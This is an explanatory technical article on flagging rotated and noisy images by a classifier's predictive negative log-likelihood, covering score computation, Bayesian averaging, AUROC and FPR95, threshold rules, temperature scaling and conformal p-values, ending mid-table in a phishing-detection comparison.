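# Detecting rotated and noisy inputs with predictive negative log-likelihood: scores, thresholds, tests and limits

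## What it means to flag a shifted input by its likelihood

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Suppose engineers train one on Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small grey pictures of upright garments in ten classes, and a user then submits an ankle boot turned by 60 degrees. The classifier has no option to reject the picture, so it returns ten probabilities that add up to one, as it would for any picture of the right size. The highest may be for "ankle boot" or "bag", and *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) points out that a model that misclassifies a rotated image can assign very high confidence to the wrong class. Whoever relies on the classifier therefore also has to decide whether to accept its answer or flag the picture for a person to check.

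Out-of-distribution detection is the study of that second decision. One simple method uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is small when the classifier gave the correct class a high probability and large when it gave that class a low one. Rotating a picture or adding noise to it tends to raise the NLL, so some researchers flag any input whose NLL exceeds the average for ordinary pictures. Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2023) tried this on Fashion-MNIST in *Scalable Spintronics-based Bayesian Neural Network for Uncertainty Estimation*, as part of a design for low-power neural network chips. Their classifier was right on 92.0% of the upright test pictures. Its accuracy fell and its NLL rose as they rotated the pictures in twelve steps of 7 degrees or added increasing amounts of random noise.

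### Altered pictures and new classes

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes and correct labels stay the same, so a rotated boot is still a boot. Under semantic shift, a new class appears, such as a teapot among the clothes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define the two formally for an image x with label y. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), while semantic shift introduces labels that had probability zero in the training distribution. The two can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. It also gives a practical reason to monitor each one. A vision system that was not trained on bicycles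 needs to report one as an unknown object, and the same system may do worse on familiar objects at night.

Rotation and noise tests are tests of covariate shift, whereas most of the literature on OOD detection is mainly concerned with new classes, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *COOkeD* (2025) still counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should be able to classify them. The detector benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does the same, on the view that a classifier should recognise a dog in a blurry image. By that convention, a detector that flags the turned boot has made a mistake. But the benchmark's formal definition seems wider. It calls a distribution OOD when nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none, and boots turned by 60 degrees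 would appear to qualify.

The confusion also appears in the rotation experiments. Ahmed and colleagues describe OOD data in their 2023 paper as inputs that belong to none of the training classes, but they test their detector on rotated and noisy images from those classes. Their results are evidence about detecting altered images of known classes, not images of new classes.

Whether to flag the rotated boot depends on what the classifier is for. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial, because a good classifier should handle such changes, but they accept it where a model should classify only inputs just like its training data, such as in medical imaging or privacy-sensitive uses. Other researchers count an input as ID if the classifier gets it right and as OOD if it does not. Under this approach, known as failure detection, the rotated boot should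 be flagged only if the network misclassifies it.

Detectors designed to find new classes also react to altered pictures. The *ImageNet-OOD* experiments of Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors across 13 network architectures, using 31,807 hand-checked images from new classes that otherwise resembled the training images. The more recent detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In one case, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the picture's rank under two of the detectors by 38.4% and 39.6%.

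### From probabilities to nats

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 1 to the top logit raises its probability to 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence of neural networks to the fast growth of the exponential function in the softmax, because small changes in the logits can change the output substantially.

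The likelihood of a label is the probability that the model gave to it. The NLL of a picture x with true label y is

NLL = −ln p(y | x)

The score uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. A true class with probability 0.99 gives a score of 0.01 nats, one with probability 0.5 gives 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 gives 4.61. The score cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. One picture whose true class got probability 0.01 adds as much to a total as about 458 pictures whose true class got 0.99.

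The NLL is closely tied to failure detection. If the classifier's top answer is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 0.5 and the NLL is at least 0.69. With more than two classes, an NLL of at least 0.69 does not imply that the top answer is wrong, because a true class with probability 0.4 can still be the top answer. Computing the NLL also requires the true label y, which a system in use does not have.

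### Averaging over many networks

Much of the work on rotation and noise uses Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, θ. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights, p(θ | D), which describes how plausible each setting is in light of the training data D. To classify a picture it averages the predictions of all these settings, each in proportion to its plausibility:

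p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Averaging helps because networks that make similar predictions on familiar pictures may make different ones on strange pictures. If one network gives the turned boot a 0.98 probability of being a boot, and another gives 0.98 to "bag", their average puts roughly half on each, so it is uncertain even though both networks were confident. Averaging does not help when all the networks make the same confident mistake.

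Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners draw a limited number T of weight settings and average the T resulting probability vectors. In variational inference, they draw from a simpler distribution with adjustable parameters that stands in for p(θ | D). Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, drew 500 networks this way for each score. Dropout, which needs fewer resources, switches off random parts of one trained network on each pass, so repeated passes over the same picture give different answers. Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability of Neural Networks at the Edge*, used a variant that randomly disables the scaling and offset parameters of certain layers, and ran the same rotation and noise tests as in 2023. An ensemble uses several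 separately trained networks, often about five, and needs that many times the memory of one network.

### The parts of the detector

Any detector of this type first gives each input x a score S(x), which should be higher for shifted inputs than for ordinary ones. In the experiments just described, the score is the NLL of the averaged prediction.

The detector flags x when its score S(x) is above a threshold λ. Raina and Schmah describe the common practice of choosing λ from held-out in-distribution samples, so the designer needs no examples of the shift. Both papers by Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting λ to the mean NLL on the test data.

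The experimenter then needs shifted inputs to test the detector. Rotation and noise are convenient because their strength can be varied. A rotation of 7 degrees is barely visible, while one of 84 degrees, the last of the twelve steps, is drastic, so a result for "rotated images" depends on the angles used.

The last part is the measurement, where results are easiest to misread. Take ten invented scores, in nats, from five upright pictures and five turned ones:

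| Pictures | Scores | Above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.30, 1.50 | 1 of 5 |
| Turned by 60° | 0.30, 0.60, 1.20, 2.30, 4.60 | 4 of 5 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the mean score of the upright pictures, the detector flags four of the five rotated pictures (a detection rate of 80%) and one of the five upright ones (a false alarm rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false alarm rate to 40%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because lowering the threshold can raise both.

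The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible λ, and the area under it equals the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random ID input, counting ties as half. The ten scores form 25 pairs of one turned and one upright picture. The turned picture scores higher in 21 pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 21.5/25, or 0.86. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

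FPR95 is the share of shifted inputs that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five upright pictures, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to rise to 1.50. Three of the five turned pictures are then accepted too, which gives an FPR95 of 60%.

The same ten scores look good by AUROC, at 0.86, and poor by FPR95, at 60%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) report a similar gap in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested whether a detector could pick out images cropped from another collection. A detector based on the top softmax probability reached an AUROC of 95.3%, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, the share of outside images it accepted when it accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. Their own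 method, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before taking the top probability. It lowered the FPR95 to 4.3%, while the AUROC rose only to 99.1%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so its meaning depends on which class a paper calls positive. Many papers, including those of Liang and colleagues and *ImageNet-OOD* by Yang and colleagues, call the ID class positive. A false positive is then a shifted input that the detector accepts, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues and Raina and Schmah call the OOD class positive. Taken literally, their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the shifted ones. On the ten scores above, that version gives 40% instead of 60%, because catching all five turned pictures means flagging every picture that scores 0.30 or more, including two upright ones. The AUROC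 is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, provided that the sign of the score is reversed along with the labels.

### Where the idea comes from

The survey by Yang and colleagues traces research on OOD detection to the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which requires only an ordinary trained classifier. The baseline uses the largest softmax probability as a measure of confidence and flags an input when that probability falls below a threshold, so it doesn't need the true label. The negative logarithm of this probability ranks inputs in the reverse order, so flagging inputs above the corresponding threshold gives the same detector, with scores in nats.

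Their experiments showed that a classifier's confidence can mislead on its own but is still useful for comparing inputs. When they fed pure Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, high enough that a person who saw only that number would have trusted the answer. But genuine digits tended to score higher still, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was 90%. In a 2023 review of work on failure detection, Yang and colleagues found that no newer detector had beaten this baseline at identifying a classifier's mistakes.

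An older practice applies the threshold to the probability density of the input, p(x). The designer fits a model of p(x) to normal data and treats any input in a region of low density as suspect. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built such a model from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and used it to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings. In the same year, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed using the novelty of a network's input to judge how far its output can be trusted, and tested the idea on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Raina and Schmah cite Bishop for the general recipe of fitting a generative model and flagging inputs of low likelihood. In that recipe, "likelihood" means p(x), which measures how common such a picture is. A picture with low p(x) can still be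 easy to classify, because a classifier's p(y | x) measures how probable each class is for a given picture.

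## How predictive negative log-likelihood is computed, and why it needs the true label

A Bayesian classifier averages the probability vectors from T random passes, and the usual score is minus the logarithm of the averaged probability of the true class y:

NLL(x, y) = −ln [ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, θₜ) ]

Here θₜ is the weight setting or dropout pattern on pass t. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) calls the version with dropout "MC dropout", short for Monte Carlo dropout.

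### The order of averaging and taking logarithms

Suppose that in three passes, the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that the turned boot is a boot. The average is 0.6, so the NLL is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. Computing the NLL for each pass first gives 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, which average to 0.61 nats.

The second number is larger because of Jensen's inequality. The curve −ln p is convex (a straight line between any two of its points lies above it), so the average of its values at several points is never less than its value at the average point. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) uses this to show that the NLL of an ensemble's averaged prediction cannot be worse than the average NLL of its members, and that the gap grows as the members disagree more. If all the passes agree, the gap is zero.

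*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the gap is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the true-class probabilities to their geometric mean, here ln(0.600/0.545), or 0.10 nats. The gap depends on the label. If the three passes put all their remaining probability on "bag" and the picture shows a bag, the true-class probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The NLL of the average is then 0.92, the average NLL is 1.19, and the gap is 0.28.

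A paper therefore has to state which version it uses. The choice matters most when one pass is far from the others. Suppose nine of ten passes give the true class a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.0001. The NLL of the average probability is 0.21 and the average NLL is 1.02, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the picture only if the NLLs are averaged. Since Bayesian methods rely on predictions differing between passes for strange pictures, averaging the NLLs will tend to raise the scores of shifted inputs more than those of ordinary ones.

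Some researchers average the logits instead of the probabilities. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* shows that this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one. For the boot, with "bag" as the only alternative, this gives a probability of 0.64 and a score of 0.44. The same three passes can therefore give a score of 0.44, 0.51 or 0.61.

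The expected score also depends on the number of passes, T. With T = 1, it equals the average NLL over single passes. As T grows, it falls towards the NLL of the full average, again by Jensen's inequality. A threshold computed with 5 passes would therefore be slightly too high for scores computed with 500.

In their 2024 paper, Ahmed and colleagues average several passes to get the final prediction and suggest measuring its uncertainty by the variance of the outputs or by the NLL. They probably mean the NLL of the averaged prediction, but readers can't confirm this because the paper doesn't include a formula for the NLL. It also doesn't give the number of passes. *Scale-Dropout* (2023), which describes another dropout method for low-power chips, includes a formula for the average over T passes. It estimates uncertainty from the variance of those passes, which can be computed without the true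 label.

### Where the label comes from

In a rotation experiment, the experimenter has the true label y because each rotated picture keeps its original label. A deployed system normally lacks this label, and if it were available, the operator could compare it directly with the classifier's answer. Labels sometimes arrive later, which allows a check after the fact. The labelled NLL is undefined for a picture of a teapot if the classifier was built for clothing, because it assigns no probability to "teapot".

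Other researchers use one set of scores to measure a classifier's quality and another to detect unusual inputs. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) reports accuracy and the Brier score, a squared-error measure that also needs labels, on MNIST handwritten digits as the rotation or sideways shift increases. For pictures from outside the digit classes, it reports the entropy and confidence of the same classifiers' predictions. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, likewise report the labelled NLL only for in-distribution data and compute their detection results from entropy.

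Researchers disagree about whether the NLL should rise when images are rotated. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) plots the NLL against the rotation angle for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and treats a stable NLL as the desired result, since a robust classifier should still label rotated images correctly. Ahmed and colleagues want the NLL to rise, because their detector recognises rotated images by their higher NLL. Each view is reasonable for its purpose, but a detector that relies on a higher NLL cannot run without the true labels.

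*Spatial-SpinDrop* (2023), a slightly earlier paper from the same research group, used a rule that needs no labels, so an operator could apply it to any incoming picture. The rule assumes that most of the confidence scores from T passes will be high and close together for in-distribution pictures, and low or scattered for others.

### Two substitutes that need no label

One way to remove the label from the NLL is to average over all the labels the picture might have. The classifier's own probabilities can serve as the weights. If pₖ is the averaged probability of class k, the score would be −ln pₖ if class k were correct, and the model gives that a probability of pₖ. The expected score is

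H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

which is the predictive entropy. It is the NLL that the model would expect to receive if its own probabilities were right. On a rotated picture those probabilities may be badly wrong, and then the entropy can be far from the actual NLL.

The other substitute assumes that the top answer is correct and computes −ln(maxₖ pₖ). This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline expressed in nats, with the same AUROC and FPR95. It is also the lowest NLL that any label could give the picture. Using the true label instead leaves the score unchanged when the classifier is right and raises it when the classifier is wrong, unless the true label ties for the highest probability.

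Four invented predictions from a ten-class classifier show how the scores compare, in nats:

| Prediction | Labelled NLL | −ln of largest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 0.95 on the true class, 0.05 on another | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Right but unsure: 0.40 on the true class, 0.30 on each of two others | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Wrong: 0.95 on a wrong class, 0.02 on the true one, 0.03 on another | 3.91 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
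| Uniform: 0.10 on every class | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The third prediction has a very high labelled NLL, 3.91, but its score based on the largest probability is 0.05, the same as for the confident correct answer in the first row. Its entropy is barely higher than in that row. No threshold on the largest probability can separate these two pictures, because the classifier's confidence is the same for both.

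The last row gives the maximum for both substitutes. With K classes, the largest probability is at least 1/K, so its negative logarithm is at most ln K. Entropy has the same maximum, which it reaches when all classes are equally likely. This maximum is 2.30 nats for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. *Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors* (2023) uses it as a target, training classifiers on MNIST and counting how many of their predictions on out-of-distribution images have an entropy near 2.30. The labelled NLL has no maximum, so its mean can exceed ln K, in which case the classifier has a worse NLL than one that always gives every class the same probability.

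The two substitutes, entropy and the largest-probability score, can rank two pictures in opposite orders. If the prediction for the first picture is split evenly between two classes, its entropy and largest-probability score are both 0.69. If the prediction for the second puts 0.55 on the top class and 0.05 on each of nine others, its entropy is 1.68 and its largest-probability score is 0.60. The second picture is then more uncertain than the first by entropy, but less uncertain by the largest-probability score.

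With several passes, we can also measure disagreement without a label. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) subtracts the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. For the three passes that were split between "boot" and "bag", the entropy of the average is 0.67 and the average entropy is 0.54. Their difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.14, whichever class is correct. Raina and Schmah call this quantity mutual information and test it as a detection score.

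Experiments on MNIST suggest that scores computed without labels can work well when the underlying predictions are good. With 5,000 training digits and pictures of clothing as the foreign inputs, the entropy of a single ordinary network reached an AUROC of 79.3%, compared with 94.2% for the entropy of the averaged Bayesian prediction and 93.8% for mutual information. With only 500 training digits, entropy reached 52.4% for the single network and 83.1% for the Bayesian average. The Bayesian network also classified more accurately, especially in the smaller experiment (92.6% against 84.2%), and these tests used new classes, so the size of the gain may not carry over to rotation or noise.

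### Why every mistake scores at least 0.693

A misclassified picture has an NLL of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, however many classes there are. This lower bound is the largest difference between the labelled score and its substitutes. *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) proves the bound from the logits and uses it to show that a network whose loss stays below ln 2 on every training example classifies all of them correctly.

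The bound also holds for the average of T passes, because the averaged probabilities still sum to one. It holds for the mean of the separate NLLs too, because that mean is never smaller than the NLL of the averaged probabilities. In both cases, the classifier's answer must be the top class of the averaged prediction. If a system takes a majority vote over the passes instead, the bound can fail. For example, suppose three passes give the true class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99, and one other class gets the rest each time. The vote is wrong by two to one, although the true class has an average probability of 0.63 and an NLL of 0.46.

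Now suppose the threshold lies below 0.693. The detector then flags every misclassified picture automatically. If e is the error rate on the shifted pictures, and q is the share of correctly classified shifted pictures that score above the threshold, then

detection rate = e + (1 − e) q

If rotation reduces accuracy to 40%, the detection rate is at least 60%, because the detector flags every misclassified picture. If it also flags a quarter of the correctly classified pictures, the rate rises to 70%. Flagging only the pictures on which the classifier's answer differs from the label would already achieve 60%, without using the probabilities. To judge what the probabilities contributed, a reader therefore needs to compare the detection rate with the error rate at the same angle or noise level.

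The same formula applies to upright pictures. Ahmed and colleagues' 2023 classifier misclassified 8.0% of them, so any threshold below 0.693 gives a false alarm rate of at least 8.0%.

The label-free scores have no such minimum. If a classifier gave all its wrong answers with 95% confidence, a threshold of 0.5 on the largest-probability score would flag none of them.

If the threshold is the mean NLL, it will usually be low enough for the bound to apply when the classifier is accurate. Margaryan and Hamelryck report mean NLLs between 0.098 and 0.433 for four classifiers with at least 96.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But two small networks that they trained from scratch on the same pictures had accuracies of 68.5% and 71.6% and mean NLLs of 0.97 and 0.88. A threshold of 0.97 flags a picture only when its true class gets a probability below 0.38, so mistakes with a true-class probability between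 0.38 and 0.5 would not be flagged. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, one network had a mean NLL of 3.06, and a mistake would not be flagged unless its true class got a probability below about 0.05. With thresholds this high, the detection rate can fall below the error rate.

The bound also affects the curves of mean NLL against rotation or noise. If a share e of the pictures is misclassified, the mean NLL is at least 0.693e, so at an error rate of 60% it is at least 0.42. Part of the rise in NLL therefore reflects the fall in accuracy. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) similarly found a correlation above 0.86 between average log-likelihood and accuracy when they compared models on ordinary test data. The correlation rose above 0.95 after they corrected each model's confidence.

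### Temperature and overconfidence

That correction, called temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so a single network's answers and accuracy do not change. The usual way to choose τ is to minimise the NLL on held-out validation data, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) describes.

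For a picture with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the labelled NLL depends on the temperature and on which class is correct:

| True class | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit 4 (top answer) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Logit 2 | 4.02 | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Logit 0 | 8.02 | 4.14 | 2.41 |

More extreme probabilities lower the NLL of correct answers and raise the NLL of these mistakes. An overconfident network, which is right less often than its probabilities imply, therefore has a high NLL on its errors. Suppose the network produces these logits for ten pictures, and the top class is correct in seven and the second class in three. At τ = 1 its confidence is 87% but its accuracy is 70%, and its mean NLL is 0.74. At τ = 2 its confidence falls to 67% and its mean NLL to 0.71.

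The labelled score separates mistakes from correct answers more widely when the network is overconfident (τ = 0.5) than at τ = 2. The largest-probability score always takes the value in the top row of the table, so at τ = 0.5 it is 0.02 whether or not the answer is right. A network can therefore do well in a labelled test partly because it is overconfident, although the same overconfidence would hide its mistakes from an operator without labels. The 0.693 bound holds at every temperature, but the mean NLL changes with temperature, and so does any threshold set at the mean.

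Temperature scaling can change how the largest softmax probability ranks inputs when there are three or more classes, although Ray says it leaves the ranking of uncertainty scores unchanged. With two classes, the ranking does stay the same. Suppose one picture has logits of 2, 0 and −8, and another has logits of 3, 0 and 0. At τ = 1 their largest probabilities are 0.88 and 0.91, so the first picture looks more suspicious. At τ = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.69, so the second does. The second picture's largest probability falls further because two other classes gain substantial probability as the temperature rises, while in the first picture only one does. Temperature can therefore change the AUROC as well as the scores, and the ODIN detector of Liang and colleagues rescales the logits for this purpose.

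NLLs from differently calibrated models are not directly comparable. Three of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Margaryan and Hamelryck tested all had 97.1% accuracy, but their mean NLLs were 0.098, 0.118 and 0.136. An NLL of 0.11 is therefore worse than average for the first classifier but better than average for the other two. Mean NLL was also a poor guide to detection. On noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted versions of the pictures, the entropy-based AUROCs were 0.70, 0.71 and 0.68, so the second classifier did slightly better than the first despite its higher mean NLL.

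Ashukha and colleagues warn that comparing log-likelihoods at poorly chosen temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking of methods. In one of their tests on ImageNet photographs, averaging an ensemble's predictions over several altered copies of each picture worsened its log-likelihood without temperature scaling but improved it with scaling. They recommend comparing models only at each one's best temperature. To estimate it, they split the test set in half at random, fit τ on one half and measure log-likelihood on the other, using five such splits. On several network designs, this removed most of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods, including dropout and variational inference, over ordinary networks. Their tests used ordinary pictures, and a temperature fitted to upright boots may not suit rotated ones. Still, a difference in raw NLL between two Bayesian designs could come largely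 from a difference in temperature.

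## Setting the threshold: the held-out mean and its alternatives

The mean threshold flags any picture whose NLL exceeds the held-out average, so its false alarm rate is the share of ID scores above their mean. That share depends on the shape of the score distribution and can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

If the scores are distributed symmetrically, half of them lie above the mean, so the false alarm rate is 50%. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail of large ones, the false alarm rate is e⁻¹, or 36.8%, whatever the mean is.

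In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the score has a normal distribution, with some mean m and standard deviation s. The mean score is exp(m + s²/2), and the logarithm of that number is s/2 standard deviations above m. The false alarm rate is therefore

1 − Φ(s/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The rate is 30.9% for s = 1 and 15.9% for s = 2. It falls to 5% only when s is about 3.3.

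Suppose an accurate and confident classifier gives 92% of its ID pictures a score of 0.05 and the other 8% a score of 2.5. The mean score is 0.246, so a detector that uses the mean as its threshold flags 8% of the pictures. Now suppose a second classifier makes the same mistakes but is less confident in some correct answers, so that 60% of its pictures score 0.05, 32% score 0.5 and 8% score 2.5. Its mean is 0.39 and its false alarm rate is 40%. The two classifiers have the same accuracy and use the same rule, but the second raises five times as many false alarms.

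This affects comparisons of detection rates. If rotation raises the average logarithm of the score by one standard deviation in each of the two log-normal cases, both models have an AUROC of 0.76, so they separate rotated pictures from upright ones equally well. But the mean threshold detects 69% of the rotated pictures when s = 1 and 50% when s = 2. The first model's 19-point lead comes entirely from its higher false alarm rate.

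### Outliers, training data and reused test pictures

The labelled NLL has no upper limit, so a few extreme scores can move the mean. Suppose 92 of 100 held-out pictures score 0.05 and the other eight score 2.5. If one of the eight scored 25 instead, perhaps because it was mislabelled, the mean would rise from 0.246 to 0.471, and the detector would stop flagging pictures with scores between those values. The median would stay at 0.05 and the 95th percentile at 2.5. Label-free scores are less affected because they cannot exceed ln K.

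The mean NLL on the training data is usually too low to use as a threshold, because a network fits its training pictures more closely than new ones. If the confident classifier had a mean training NLL of 0.01, a threshold at that value would flag every held-out picture, even the easy ones that score 0.05.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest taking the mean from the test data. If an experimenter then measures the false alarm rate on the same pictures, the result doesn't independently test whether the threshold works on new ones, though a single average over thousands of pictures probably won't overfit much. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using separate sets of pictures to train the network, choose the threshold λ and measure false alarms.

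### Quantiles, spreads and fixed confidence levels

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, object to thresholds chosen by intuition or from a plot, because the user can't tell how often such a threshold will flag normal inputs by mistake. Setting the threshold at a high quantile of the held-out scores largely solves this problem. About 5% of ID inputs score above the 95th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. A threshold at the third quartile gives a false alarm rate of about 25%.

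Another common choice is the mean plus k standard deviations. It gives a known false alarm rate only if the designer knows the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality bounds the rate at 1/(1 + k²) for any shape, but for k = 2 this bound is 20%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% takes k = 4.36, which is far larger than most distributions need.

These are the false alarm rates of the four rules for the distributions above, with a normal distribution as the symmetric case:

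| ID scores | Mean | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Third quartile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 2.3% | 25% | 5% |
| Exponential | 36.8% | 5.0% | 25% | 5% |
| Log-normal, s = 1 | 30.9% | 3.7% | 25% | 5% |
| Log-normal, s = 2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | 25% | 5% |
| 92% at 0.05, 8% at 2.5 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0% |

A quantile threshold can miss its target rate when scores are tied. In the last row, the top 8% of scores are all 2.5, so a threshold flags either all of those pictures or none of them and can't flag exactly 5%.

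A designer can also skip the held-out data and flag any picture whose largest class probability is below a fixed level such as 0.9, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.105 nats on the largest-probability score. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, each accepted answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. However, this rule does not control the false alarm rate, which changes with the temperature. The picture with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has a largest probability of 0.87 at τ = 1, so the rule flags it, but at τ = 0.5 the probability is 0.98 and the rule accepts it.

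### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can have the right false alarm rate overall but very different rates for different classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on the largest logit had false alarm rates between 2.5% and 8.8%, depending on which class the classifier predicted. On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, the rates ran from 0% to 24.1%. The highest rate for any detector was 99.2%, on the ID images that the classifier had assigned to one traffic sign class. That detector was based on a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around normal data.

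The overall rate therefore also depends on how common each class is. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes while the pictures within each class stay the same. If half the pictures belong to a class with a 2.5% false alarm rate and half to a class with an 8.8% rate, the overall rate is 5.7%. It rises to 8.2% if the second class grows to nine tenths of the pictures. A clothing shop that sells mostly boots in winter could get more false alarms even if the quality of its pictures stays the same.

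Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, which needs no true labels when the detector is running. With these thresholds, the false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 all lay between 5.0% and 5.1%. On new images, chance alone should spread the rates by about 0.7 percentage points, because CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 test images per class. Guarrera and colleagues therefore probably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds, so the result doesn't show how even the rates would be on new data.

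The effect on missed detections was mixed. With the largest-logit score, the average share of outside images that the detector missed rose from 39% to 42% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 57% to 65% for an ImageNet network, but fell from 73% to 71% for a CIFAR-100 network. Guarrera and colleagues also point out that a class with very few held-out images has too little data for a meaningful threshold of its own.

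### Conformal p-values

A quantile from a finite sample is only an estimate, and in a small sample it can be a poor one. Conformal methods adjust for this. They compare the score of a new input x with n held-out ID scores and compute

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x when p(x) is at most α, the false alarm rate that the designer is willing to accept.

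With n = 999 and α = 5%, the denominator is 1,000, so the detector flags x if at most 49 held-out scores are at least as large as x's. It would flag a picture with 12 such scores (p = 0.013) and accept one with 80 (p = 0.081). The threshold is in effect the 50th largest held-out score. When an ordinary ID picture's score is ranked together with the 999 held-out scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50, or possibly less if there are ties.

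The added 1 matters most in small samples. With 20 held-out scores, a rule that flags x when at most 5% of them are at least as large as x's score would still flag x if one were, and the false alarm rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rule flags x only when its score exceeds all 20, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the detector needs at least 19 held-out scores to flag anything at the 5% level and at least 99 at the 1% level.

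The argument assumes that the held-out inputs and the new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data collected over time or across locations often are not. The designer must also fix the scoring method, including its temperature and number of passes, before computing the held-out scores, and must not have trained the network on the held-out inputs.

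Conformal calibration works with any score, but a detector in use still needs one that can be computed without labels. A classifier like Ahmed and colleagues' from 2023 also misclassifies 8.0% of upright pictures, so a labelled-NLL threshold set to flag only 5% of upright pictures would miss some of those mistakes.

### Conformal thresholds in practice

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on a task where false alarms are expensive: finding phishing and spam among emails. They used three language models to score the emails. BERT was trained for the task, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general-purpose models, received only a prompt asking for a probability of phishing. The target was a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The ordinary threshold came from a validation set and the conformal one from 2,000 legitimate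 emails. On 7,991 test emails, the results were:

| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary: false alarms | Ordinary: detections | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
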